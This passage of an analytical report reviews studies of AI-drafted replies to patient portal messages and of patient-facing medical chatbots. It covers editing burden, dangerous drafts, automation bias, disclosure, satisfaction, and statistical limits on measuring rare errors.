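Drafts may still make the work less tiring. At Stanford, clinicians reported lower task load and less emotional exhaustion during the pilot, even though they saved no time. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may take less mental effort than writing. The study compared two periods, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool.

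Drafts did not clearly reduce after-hours replies either. In the Columbia study, the share of replies that clinicians sent after hours changed by a non-significant 0.61 percentage points. Yesil reports that this average combines opposite effects. When patients asked about test results during the day, using a draft reduced after-hours replies by 3.67 points. When patients wrote outside working hours, using a draft increased them by 4.52 points, perhaps because a ready-made answer made it easier to reply from home. These results depended on how the researchers defined working hours, so they are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests.

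### How much clinicians have to change

In July 2026, several reports warned that flawed drafts could add to doctors' workload. Their source was *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a Dartmouth College study by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026). The team tested the models on two sets of 300 real messages and one set of 100 partly synthetic ones. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) described the study as an analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, but nearly all of those were used for training. No clinician edited the drafts for a live patient, and nobody timed any editing.

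The researchers compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. A separate language model matched the two sentence by sentence and estimated what the clinician would have had to delete and add. These estimates give precision, the share of the draft that could stay, and recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combined them into a single score, the harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either number is low.

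The best commercial model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions based on the themes of good replies, had a recall of 0.43 and a precision of 0.20, meaning that its drafts covered nearly half of what the clinician wanted to write, but the clinician would have deleted four fifths of the text. Its average combined score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in edits. The score does not measure how much work the drafts save, because it excludes reading time and counts additions and deletions equally, even though writing a sentence takes much longer than deleting one.

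The score also counts any difference from one clinician's reply as a fault. When the researchers used another clinician's reply as the draft, it scored only 0.24. By this measure, the best model's drafts were about as useful as a colleague's, which doesn't fit well with co-author Sarah Preum's comment that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Two doctors can give different answers that are both sound, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a draft is bad.

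The study has stronger evidence that the drafts contained too few questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but such questions appeared in 2% of drafts from three small models without special instructions. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, so they tended to explain the problem before they had enough information about it. Many of the clinicians' replies came from paid experts following a guide to good answers, so the gap may be smaller in a busy clinic. Special training raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 29%, which suggests that developers can correct much of this fault.

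Doctors' estimates of the time saved are modest. Timothy Burdick, a family physician and co-author, said in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that drafts would help substantially only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of the content. Both figures are impressions, and the studies at Stanford, UC San Diego and Groningen found no such time saving.

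The amount of editing work also depends on the message's subject. Poursoltan and colleagues examined physicians' changes to AI-written messages, and Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, reports that messages involving clinical interpretation took the most time each. Scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hospital could probably remove many of them by giving the model access to the clinic's calendar. Corrections to medical interpretations are harder to eliminate because they require a clinician's judgement.

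Drafts from newer models seem to need less correction. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, October 2026) compared Epic's drafts with those from two hospital-run systems, one based on GPT-4.1 and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing their source. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 and 4.39 for the hospital's systems. The clinicians also expected to spend much less effort editing the better drafts, but the researchers had selected the messages and did not measure editing time. The early findings on use and workload, which come mostly from GPT-4, may therefore understate the benefits of a service built today.

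### Drafts that could cause harm

The clearest figures on dangerous drafts come from a 2023 simulation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reported in *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 invented 100 cancer patients with questions about symptoms, an oncologist edited the cases to make them realistic, and GPT-4 then drafted replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered 26 messages each in their own words and later edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send.

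The oncologists judged that an unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Two oncologists assessed each of 56 drafts and one assessed each of the other 44, so these percentages are shares of ratings rather than drafts. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to make the urgency clear. Errors in medical knowledge were less often the problem.

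Cancer patients can become seriously ill quickly, and every invented message concerned a symptom. The share of dangerous drafts is probably lower in a primary care inbox, which also contains repeat prescription requests and thank-you notes. The model is also several generations old. Still, the figures show that a fluent draft from a capable model could be dangerous, so a reviewer needed to check it.

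### Why approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears

In Boston, AI drafts changed the content of oncologists' replies, which suggests that the oncologists didn't use them only to save typing. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the oncologists' own replies. The drafts less often told patients to come in for an examination and more often explained how to look after themselves at home.

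Chen and colleagues see signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, and of anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees influences their own. The increase in agreement between oncologists who answered the same message is consistent with both. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, it rose from 0.10 for replies they wrote themselves to 0.52 for edited drafts. This could be an improvement if the drafts were good, because patients would get more consistent advice. But if a draft underestimates an emergency, several doctors may make the same mistake.

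The results do not show how many of the dangerous drafts would have reached a patient. The oncologists recognised the danger in the drafts they marked as harmful, and the article does not report whether any of those errors remained after editing. Some of the similarity is also harmless, because a doctor has little reason to delete a useful paragraph about side effects.

To count the errors that staff miss, researchers have to know in advance which drafts are wrong. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues planted errors in some of the drafts that primary care physicians reviewed. Seegmiller and colleagues cite that work in warning that drafts may contain clinically significant errors and lower the standard of care. The published evaluations from Colorado, Wisconsin and Groningen give no count of wrong statements or omissions that reached patients.

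Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch because, unlike a wrong dose, they are not on the screen for the nurse to question. A draft reply to a patient with a rash may be polite and well organised but fail to ask about breathing. To notice this, the nurse has to think about the case independently before comparing the result with the draft, which takes time and is the part of the work that the draft is supposed to reduce.

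Reviewers may also become less careful as the drafts improve. Suppose a model makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 drafts and reviewers catch two thirds of them, so about 33 reach patients. If a better model makes only 50, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch only one third, about 33 still reach patients. Chen and colleagues warn of this loss of vigilance, but nobody has yet measured it in a working patient chat service.

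Correcting a draft can also introduce new mistakes. In *Editing with AI*, nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a model's draft directly or instructing the model to revise it. Direct editing was precise but took more effort than instructing the model, which introduced errors. The model's answers were generally accurate, but the researchers observed automation bias here too.

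There is also good evidence that staff don't simply approve every draft. Reviewers who use one draft in five are clearly judging which ones are worth using. Physicians at UW Health left only 202 of 7,605 drafts unchanged or nearly so, and clinicians in Groningen rejected or rewrote most of theirs. Hu and colleagues report that, in examples from UC San Diego, physicians kept the pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest.

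This selectiveness lowers the risk, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch dangerous errors. They may discard drafts for their tone or length, then send a pleasant, concise one that underestimates an emergency. The 202 nearly unchanged drafts made up about 15% of those the physicians used. For those messages, the patient's safety depended almost entirely on the model's text being right or the physician having read it properly.

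Human replies also contain mistakes, which is another argument for drafts. At NYU Langone, 16 primary care physicians compared 344 pairs of AI and human replies without knowing which was which. William Small, who led the study, concluded that chatbots with access to patient data can write drafts "similar in quality to human providers", NYU Langone reports. If drafts are about as accurate as staff replies on average, imperfect review need not make the service less safe than before. However, average quality is a poor guide to rare, severe errors, and 344 pairs are too few to compare how often those occur.

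A clinician's approval still provides a safeguard that unread drafts lack. Its advantage over live review of an agent is that the clinician can stop a bad answer before the patient sees it. But a hospital should not treat a click on "send" as proof that somebody checked the medical content.

### Patients' satisfaction and the effect of disclosure

Patients seem to like AI-drafted replies at least as much as replies from staff, if they do not know AI was involved. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people for Duke University's health system. Respondents were more satisfied with replies written by AI than with those written by people, by an average of 0.30 points on a five-point scale.

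The preference reversed when the researchers named the author, and respondents were less satisfied if told that AI had written the reply than if told that a person had. Labels had a similar effect in the earlier experiment with forum answers. Overall satisfaction in the Duke survey still remained above 75% regardless of the author. Anand Chowdhury, a co-author, called the results "reassuring" and told Healio (2025) that disclosure "won't alienate patients".

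That reading is reasonable for people answering a survey, but patients who are worried about a symptom and hoping to hear from their own doctor might react more strongly. The survey also compared replies written by AI with replies written by people, whereas a hospital using this system sends AI drafts that staff have checked. Knowing that a trusted doctor edited the draft could reduce the effect of disclosure, or patients could feel that the doctor had not taken the time to write to them.

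Satisfaction is a poor check on medical quality. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* also found higher satisfaction with AI replies than with clinicians' replies to questions from real health records, although the raters were not the patients who had asked the questions. The raters were most satisfied with the AI's answers about cardiology, while clinicians rated its answers about endocrinology highest for information quality and empathy. Satisfaction with the clinicians' replies was related to length, so brevity may have lowered their ratings.

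Health systems have handled disclosure differently. UW Health told patients in general terms that AI might help to draft replies but did not label individual messages. UCHealth added a line to each draft stating that it was "automatically generated and then edited by" the named member of staff. UCHealth's label gives patients more information and a reason to question an answer that seems wrong. However, patients who read that a member of staff edited the reply may assume that the medical advice was checked more thoroughly than it was.

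## Pilots in surgery, children's intensive care and urology

In three small hospital studies, patients or parents asked a chatbot questions and received its answers without staff approving them first. The studies reported encouraging results, but each measured something different, so scores of 99% in one and 79% in another don't show which chatbot is better.

### Parents' questions in intensive care

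More than 85% of parents with a child in intensive care report persistent gaps in the information they receive, according to *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding* (Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let 14 parents at a children's hospital in Houston question a chatbot for ten minutes each between August and December 2024.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before each session, the lead investigator entered the child's latest progress notes, laboratory and imaging results and current medicines into its instructions. It could therefore answer questions about that child, but the manual work would make it hard to offer the service to many families. Nobody supervised the chat, but the lead investigator went through the transcript with the parents afterwards to deal with possible errors.

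Parents asked a median of six questions, most commonly about treatment. They gave a thumbs-up to 44 of the 46 answers they rated. Other ratings were lost because the platform deleted its data after 30 days. In a survey after the session, the median score for overall value was 5 out of 6. Eight of the 14 parents gave a 9 or 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend the chatbot, and none gave less than 7. The lead investigator also ran this survey, just after discussing the transcript with the parents, so politeness and personal attention may have raised the scores.

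The clinician responsible for the child's orders and the bedside nurse read the transcript separately. Both groups rated the quality of the answers at a median of 5 out of 6. Nurses were less comfortable with routine bedside use, with a median of 4 compared with 5 for the ordering clinicians (p = 0.004). Hunter and colleagues don't explain the difference, but nurses may have been thinking of the follow-up questions they would have to answer.

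### Eight errors in 1,225 sentences

The lead investigator and the child's ordering clinician also independently checked every sentence the chatbot had written. They could mark an error as minor (unlikely to cause harm and easy to clear up), moderate (likely to cause confusion) or severe (likely to harm the child or parent). They disagreed about 30 of the 1,225 sentences. A third intensive care physician judged 22 of these accurate and eight wrong.

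The final error rate was 0.7%, and all eight errors were minor. They concerned clinical nuance, the reason for giving a medicine and medical details that the chatbot reported inappropriately.

Hunter and colleagues call the agreement between the two raters excellent, with a coefficient of 0.98 out of 1. Nearly all of that agreement was on sentences that both considered accurate. Every confirmed error came from the 30 disputed sentences, so the raters did not independently find any of the same errors, unless some of their disputes were only about severity. When two raters find different errors, there are probably others that both missed. The true number of errors may still be small, but it is probably higher than eight.

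Counting by sentence also produces a low error rate because the chatbot wrote about 88 sentences per conversation. The paper does not report how the eight errors were spread, so the share of conversations containing an error could be anywhere from 7% (all eight in one conversation) to 57% (each in a different conversation). The 0.7% figure therefore can't be compared with the 5% of Mo's conversations in which doctors found inaccuracies.

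A long-winded chatbot has an advantage under this method. If it adds ten correct but unnecessary sentences to each answer, its error rate falls even though it makes the same mistakes. Omissions don't affect the rate, because raters have no sentence to mark as wrong, so a chatbot could score 100% for its answer to the patient with the rash without asking about breathing.

The absence of severe errors is also weak evidence of safety because there were only 14 conversations. Even if one conversation in six contained a severe error, a study of this size would have about an 8% chance of finding none.

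The team plans a randomised trial with about 135 parents, comparing the chatbot with standard online health resources. The main outcome will be how likely parents are to recommend what they used. The trial can show whether parents prefer the chatbot to a website, but not whether it explains things as well as a nurse or doctor. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that testing knowledge and anxiety, and observing how parents and staff communicate, would be more objective.

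### Felix and the questions it passed on

Felix was a text-message assistant for patients of Women's College Hospital in Toronto who were recovering at home from hip arthroscopy, a keyhole operation on the hip joint. Dwyer, Hoit and colleagues published the original paper in 2023. Memora Health, the hospital's technology partner, announced it that April in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent (Chatbot) for Hip Arthroscopy Patients* (2023).

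The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Surgical Care* (Hall, Perrotta and colleagues, 2025) classes Felix as a hybrid system, which combines fixed rules with machine learning that interprets messages. Felix did not use a large language model to write its answers, so its error rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the way the Felix researchers counted its successes is still instructive.

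Felix sent 26 patients automated messages about pain, wound care and exercises for six weeks, and patients could text questions back. They asked 128. The published percentages give roughly these numbers:

| What happened to the question | Share | Questions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Felix answered it adequately by itself | 31% | 40 |
| Felix put the patient in touch with the care team | 48% | 61 |
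| Felix did not handle it appropriately | 21% | 27 |

The 79% that Felix "handled appropriately" is the sum of the top two rows. Women's College Hospital's *Enhancing experience and access at the touch of a button*, part of its annual report, explains that the figure includes questions passed to the care team, but does not give the 31% that Felix handled without staff. A reader could easily think that Felix had handled four fifths of the questions without them.

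Passing a question on to staff is often the right decision. But a program that answered every message with "Please call the clinic" could score close to 100% for appropriate handling while staff still did all the work. It would also look very safe, because it would never give wrong medical advice. A hospital therefore needs to know what percentage of messages the program handles appropriately, what percentage it answers itself, and how long patients wait after it passes a question on.

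An AI agent shouldn't be expected to handle every patient question independently, because even staff can't resolve them all with advice alone. *Utility and Safety of Artificial Intelligence for Patient‐Initiated Contact After Functional Rhinoplasty* (Palmer, Michlin and colleagues, 2025) covers 181 calls and messages from patients in roughly the first week after nose surgery. Staff resolved 73% with routine counselling, and the other 27% required action, most often a prescription for pain medicine. If the proportions are similar after hip surgery, Felix answered fewer than half of the questions that needed only advice.

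Newer models might do much better. Palmer and colleagues turned the calls into 48 test questions and asked two experts whether they would be comfortable with a patient receiving the chatbot's answer instead of speaking to staff. Both experts approved 46 of the answers from ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini), including all six about possible complications, but only 22 from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. No patients used the chatbots in this test, and the experts did not score the staff's answers.

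Passing questions on protects patients only if the software detects when to do so. Felix was confused in 63% of interactions and detected this in 65% of those, so it missed its own confusion in about 22% of all interactions. Ten of the 128 questions had safety implications. Felix handled seven of these correctly, by giving the right advice, forwarding the question or telling the patient to seek care. Reviewers judged the other three responses potentially unsafe, though no patient came to harm. With only ten such questions, the results are compatible with a true rate of potentially unsafe responses between about 7% and 65%, so the study can't show how safely Felix handles them.

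The phrase "completed autonomously" can mislead in the same way. Hall and colleagues describe Dora, an automated telephone assistant that called 202 patients after cataract surgery while two ophthalmologists supervised. Dora completed 96.5% of the calls without help from staff, but the published breakdown of its decisions implies that it recommended a clinician's review in about 40% of cases.

### Urology patients and their doctors

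Patients preparing for urological surgery at the University Medical Center in Mannheim, Germany, tried a chatbot based on GPT-4 between February and July 2024. Carl, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, enrolled 300 patients, and 292 completed the study. Their median age was 64, about twice the average age in the Mo trial, and only 8% had previously used a language model for medical questions.

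Patients spoke to a tablet and heard the answers read aloud. Study staff introduced the chatbot, warned that it could invent facts and corrected inaccurate answers. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 89% of patients found the medical content understandable, 81% said the chatbot had answered their questions completely and 67% found the information useful.

The survey also found that 53% of patients agreed the chatbot answered their questions better than search engines. Asked to compare it with a urologist, 23% disagreed that the chatbot was easier to understand and 21% disagreed that it gave better answers. About 70% chose the neutral option, so fewer than one in ten agreed with either statement.

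Carl and colleagues conclude that patients rated urologists higher than the chatbot for understandable answers. More patients disagreed than agreed that the chatbot was clearer, but disagreement counted in the urologists' favour even when a patient thought the two were equally clear. Other patients with that opinion may have chosen "neutral". The survey shows that few patients considered the chatbot better than a urologist, but not that most considered it worse.

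This result is compatible with the similar satisfaction scores in the Mo trial, where two randomly assigned groups rated conversations they had just had. In Mannheim, all patients used the chatbot and compared it with their general impression of urologists, since no urologist answered the same questions in the study. Some may have been thinking of a doctor they had trusted for years. They were also in a urology department before an operation, where saying they preferred a chatbot to the surgeons could be awkward. Carl and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have given socially acceptable answers.

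The hospital could have measured satisfaction as the Mo trial did by randomly assigning half of the patients to ask a urologist their questions, then giving everyone the same questionnaire. The result might well have been different. *Automated conversational agents for post-intervention follow-up* (Geoghegan, Scarborough and colleagues, 2021) includes a 2019 study by Bibault and colleagues in which patients rated a chatbot's answers above those that physicians gave in real time.

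Carl and colleagues found no link between age and patients' preferences, and suggest that chatbots are accessible to elderly patients. This conclusion is too strong, because staff guided everyone through the session and the study excluded people with cognitive impairments. Better-educated patients and those who had used chatbots before were less likely to rate the chatbot above a urologist. For those who had used chatbots, this may be because they had already seen one make mistakes.

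### A randomised comparison with nurses

One trial in Hall and colleagues' review, published by Yahagi, Hiruta and colleagues in 2024, compared ChatGPT with conventional education by an anaesthesia nurse. It randomly divided 100 patients awaiting anaesthesia into two equal groups. Patients in the chatbot group could ask ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) about the operation or the anaesthetic, and an anaesthesiologist reviewed the information for errors.

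Anxiety fell before surgery in the chatbot group and stayed lower afterwards, and the change over time differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.015). This is better evidence of a benefit than a high satisfaction score alone, although the anaesthesiologist's review may have helped reassure patients. Patients gave the answers an average of 3 out of 4 for satisfaction, but only 2 out of 4 for improving their understanding and for relevance compared with a nurse's answers. The review lists no matching satisfaction score for patients who received only the nurse's education.

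Patients having a hip replacement found ChatGPT's descriptions of their care more credible than those by orthopaedic surgeons, according to Healio's *Patients rate ChatGPT health care descriptions as more credible than those from surgeons* (2025). Like the forum studies, this comparison tested only written text, not conversations.

### How typical the satisfaction and engagement figures are

Hall and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of surgical chatbots from 2019 to 2024, with 6,619 patients. Only one study tested generative AI. Satisfaction ranged from 60% to 82% and engagement from 35% to 83%. Felix was near the top of the satisfaction range, with 80% of patients agreeing that it had helped them understand how to manage at home. The approval ratings in Houston and Mannheim are therefore not unusual, even though those chatbots used much newer technology.

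The ranges are rough guides because the studies measured different things. One counted the patients who found the chatbot helpful, and another counted those who found its information clear. The lowest satisfaction figure and the highest engagement figure come from one conference abstract, which is unclear about how the researchers collected the data.

Engagement also depends on how patients come to use the chatbot. In Houston and Mannheim, staff gave people a device and stayed nearby, so nearly everyone who enrolled finished the session. In one of the reviewed studies, patients had to activate a chatbot themselves after kidney stone surgery, and only seven of 20 did. Six of the others had misplaced the instructions.

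High approval does not necessarily mean that a service has improved, either. *Automated Text-Messaging After Hip Arthroscopy* (2022) describes a randomised trial of 121 patients who had the same kind of operation as Felix's users. Half received automated text messages in addition to the usual communication. Of these patients, 96% would choose the messages again, but they were no more satisfied with their care than the control group.

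Patients who use a chatbot a lot may be the ones who are recovering well. In a study of 1,338 joint replacement patients in Hall and colleagues' review, those who later had to return to hospital had sent an average of 3.9 messages, compared with 12.7 for the others. The patients who returned may have felt too ill to write, or preferred to phone the clinic. Ratings from a chatbot's most active users can therefore leave out many of the patients who most needed good advice.

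## What the accuracy, safety and satisfaction figures can support

Researchers can tell whether an AI agent does a job as well as staff only if they measure both in the same way. Most field evaluations did this for one outcome or none. They also tested the agents under conditions that other services may not share.

| System | Task | Supervision | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo | Medical advice in an insurer's chat | Doctor reviewed each message within 15 minutes and wrote to the patient at the end | Mental distress, paperwork, attachments |
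| AMIE | History and possible diagnoses before a visit | Physician watched every chat | Emergencies, pregnancy, mental health, people with only a phone |
| Reception chatbot in Shenzhen | Questions at a hospital desk | Nurse reviewed answers that an alert flagged | Users under 18 |
| PreA | History and report before a specialist visit | Specialist saw every patient afterwards | Psychological disorders, people under 20 or over 80 |
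| GPT-4 drafts in Colorado | Draft replies to patients' messages | Staff edited or replaced each draft | All but nine clinics |
| Intensive care chatbot in Houston | Parents' questions about their child | None during the chat, review with parents afterwards | Parents who did not speak English, families a physician ruled out |
| Felix | Questions after hip surgery | Care team took over some questions | Patients having other operations |
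| Urology chatbot in Mannheim | Questions before surgery | Staff on site corrected answers | Cognitive impairment, psychiatric conditions |

The next table gives the main results and shows which outcomes the researchers also measured for staff.

| System | Accuracy | Safety | Satisfaction | Compared with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo | No inaccuracy in 95% of conversations | 1 of 298 conversations had potentially dangerous inaccuracies | 4.58 out of 5 (doctors only: 4.42) | Satisfaction |
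| AMIE | Final diagnosis on the list in 90% of cases | No safety stops in 100 chats | Mostly good ratings | Diagnosis lists and treatment plans |
| Reception chatbot | 4.18 out of 5 (nurses: 4.23) | 4.03 out of 5 (nurses: 4.00) | 3.91 out of 5 (nurses: 3.39) | All three |
| PreA | Diagnosis agreed with specialist's notes in 66.7% of cases | Not an outcome | 3.99 out of 5 (usual visit: 3.41) | Satisfaction, and reports against doctors' notes |
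| Drafts in Colorado | No error count (staff used 12% of drafts) | No count | Survey of staff only | None |
| Intensive care chatbot | 99.3% of sentences accurate | No severe errors in 14 conversations | Median 5 out of 6 | None |
| Felix | 79% of questions handled appropriately, 31% without staff | 3 of 10 answers to safety questions potentially unsafe | 80% found it helpful | None |
| Urology chatbot | Not measured | Not measured | 81% said it answered completely | Patients' general opinion of urologists |

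Only the reception trial compared the software with staff on all three outcomes, and its chatbot's tasks were the least medical. The Mo trial compared patients' ratings. The AMIE study compared written diagnoses and plans, but didn't measure how often clinicians make errors when interviewing patients by chat. None of the studies in which software gave medical advice includes an error rate for staff doing the same job.

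The accuracy figures can't be ranked because they measure different things, and even one set of conversations can give several rates. Lizée and colleagues report that doctors rated 45 of Mo's messages as poor and hid three more, together 3.8% of all its messages. If each of these 48 messages came from a different conversation, 14% of the 340 conversations that patients started with Mo contained one. The doctors gave only 5% of completed conversations a negative overall rating.

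### What a clean safety record can rule out

The doctors judged none of Mo's 298 completed conversations dangerous overall, but this doesn't mean the true rate of dangerous conversations is zero.

If 1% of an agent's conversations are dangerous, the chance that any one conversation is not dangerous is 0.99, and the chance that none of 298 is dangerous is 0.99 to the power of 298, or about 0.05. An agent with a true rate of 1% would therefore have no dangerous conversations in about one in 20 trials of this size. With a true rate of 0.5%, it would have none in more than a fifth of them.

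Statisticians turn this reasoning around to calculate an upper limit. They look for the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of conversations. Solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Unless the sample is very small, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

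| Conversations without an event | Upper limit | Events a year at that rate in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (intensive care chatbot, severe errors) | 19.3% | 19,300 |
| 100 (AMIE, safety stops) | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 298 (Mo, dangerous overall) | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 (for comparison) | 0.1% | 100 |

A service with 100,000 conversations a year, 1% of them dangerous, would have 1,000 dangerous conversations a year, or almost three a day. Not all of them would injure someone, because a patient may ignore bad advice or recover anyway. But no operator would consider such a service safe, and Mo's clean record only just rules out a rate that high.

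The true rate could be much lower than the upper limit. If only one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, the same service would have ten a year, and a trial of 298 conversations would have a 97% chance of finding none. The trial therefore can't show whether the service would have ten dangerous conversations a year or several hundred.

The formula applies only when there were no events. Doctors found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one of Mo's conversations, although they did not judge that conversation dangerous overall. One event in 298 is a rate of 0.3%, with an upper limit of about 1.6%. The large service would therefore have about 340 such conversations a year, and possibly as many as 1,600.

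These limits also assume that reviewers notice every dangerous conversation and that later conversations resemble the tested ones. Either assumption may be wrong. If reviewers notice only half of the dangerous conversations, the upper limit for the true rate doubles, to about 2% for Mo. Mo's trial lasted three weeks and included no patients over 67, so the limit doesn't apply to a winter flu season or to a service with many older patients.

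The calculation also treats conversations as independent, but software can repeat a mistake. If a model has a wrong dose for one medicine, it may give that dose to everyone who asks. A small trial may find no errors because none of its patients take this medicine, while a large service would make the same error many times.

Changing the model also weakens the evidence. Brodeur and colleagues replaced AMIE's model after 50 chats, so the 100 chats without a safety stop include only 50 for each model. For either model alone, the upper limit on the rate of safety stops is 5.8%.

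### Why supervised results do not give the unsupervised rate

In a supervised service, an agent's error usually harms a patient only if the supervisor fails to correct it in time. Suppose an agent gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations and supervising doctors correct 90% of these cases before the patient acts. Dangerous advice then goes uncorrected in 0.1% of conversations, or 100 a year in the large service. If the operator removes the doctors and nothing else changes, the number rises to 1,000.

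Researchers can't predict this increase from the supervised result alone. An agent that gives dangerous advice in 0.2% of conversations would produce the same 0.1% if its supervisors caught only half the cases. To tell these two agents apart, researchers have to know how often supervisors intervened and how many errors they missed.

The Mo and AMIE studies have some of this information. Mo's doctors hid three messages and had to take over the conversation each time. This happened in 0.9% of the 340 conversations patients started with Mo. At that rate, a service with 100,000 conversations a year would have about 900 in which a doctor hid a message. With only three cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 2,600. For AMIE, Brodeur and colleagues describe three occasions in 100 chats when the physician stepped in with a remark, which would be about 3,000 a year at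 the same volume. Press reports on the published version put the number of occasions in the study at five or six.

Even these counts don't measure how often the agent would make errors unsupervised. Doctors may have hidden a message that a patient would have ignored, or they may have missed a worse one. If they had not intervened, the agent might have corrected itself later in the conversation or made things worse.

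People can also overestimate how much protection supervision gives. El Arab and colleagues point out that having a professional at the end of a process doesn't show that the review was informed, timely or independent enough to control the risk. None of the 28 reports they reviewed evaluated who was accountable after an AI-related error or how patients could obtain redress. An operator that removes supervision therefore can't assume that the supervision was either fully effective or useless.

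### How often doctors make mistakes

The Mo trial has no error rate for the doctors' own chats to set beside the 5% of Mo's conversations that contained inaccuracies.

*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025) gives error rates for physicians and GPT-4, although not in a live service. Seventeen oncologists in China supplied 4,257 records of written consultations with cancer patients from January 2020 to March 2024. In May and June 2024, the researchers gave the patients' messages to GPT-4. Two oncologists then rated the physicians' and GPT-4's answers, and a third helped settle disagreements.

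The researchers divided the records into patient education, where patients wanted to understand a symptom or test result, and medical decision-making, where they wanted help choosing a treatment or managing their health.

| Share of answers | Physicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient education: any error | 4.95% | 7.61% |
| Patient education: potentially harmful | 3.60% | 4.86% |
| Medical decisions: any error | 2.01% | 3.12% |
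| Medical decisions: potentially harmful | 1.48% | 2.85% |

The abstract gives 3.12% and 2.01% as the shares of answers that could lead to adverse outcomes. In the detailed results, those are the shares with any error, and the shares that could harm a patient are 2.85% and 1.48%. The correct figures are both lower, but the relative gap between them is wider.

The published significance tests are also hard to reconcile with the counts. The researchers report no significant difference in accuracy or safety for patient education and conclude that GPT-4 performs comparably to physicians there. But a standard test for paired answers gives p-values of at most about 0.0003 for accuracy and 0.03 for safety, no matter how the two sources' errors overlapped. GPT-4 therefore seems to have made more errors than the physicians in both groups of questions. These p-values somewhat overstate the evidence,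 because the test treats the records as independent although each oncologist supplied many of them.

The reviewers judged that five of GPT-4's answers and seven of the physicians' contained the most serious kind of error, one that could cause significant harm. These numbers are too small to show whose answers were safer.

Several features of the study put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. It couldn't ask questions, while the physicians could and already knew many of the patients. The researchers also deleted its disclaimers and its recommendations to seek professional advice, to keep reviewers from recognising its answers. This may have made some answers look more dangerous than they were. In one case, GPT-4 attributed persistent back pain in a patient with a history of breast cancer to the muscles and bones, whereas a physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. Such an answer is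 less dangerous if it also tells the patient to see a doctor.

The physicians' figures have weaknesses too. Only 17 of the 60 invited oncologists took part, and they supplied their own records, which may have been better than average. But they averaged only 5.2 years of experience, and the less experienced ones made most of the errors. A clinic with more senior staff might have a lower error rate.

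GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current agent that can ask questions might do much better. The study's figures for physicians are of more lasting use. Physicians gave potentially harmful answers in 1.5% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of question, so it would be unfair to expect an agent to make no errors. The rate for patient education was more than twice the rate for medical decisions, even though the same doctors answered both. A clinic therefore needs to measure its own error rate rather than borrow one from a service with different questions.

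### How many conversations a fair comparison needs

Suppose an agent makes potentially harmful errors in 3% of conversations and staff make them in 2%. A small study would probably miss this difference, even though it amounts to 1,000 more conversations with such errors in every 100,000.

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. The number of conversations needed in each group is then approximately

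n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 3% and 2%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 conversations per group.

Small differences between rates require very large studies because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference. Distinguishing 10% from 5% takes about 430 conversations per group. Distinguishing 0.3% from 0.2%, which would be more typical rates for serious errors, takes about 39,000 per group.

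No one scored the doctors' conversations in the Mo trial, and the trial would have been too small for most such comparisons anyway. With 298 conversations per group and inaccuracies in 5% of Mo's, it would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the doctors' rate was about 1% or lower, or about 11% or higher. The telemedicine study had 1,893 records on medical decisions. Two independent groups of that size would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference between 3% and 2%.

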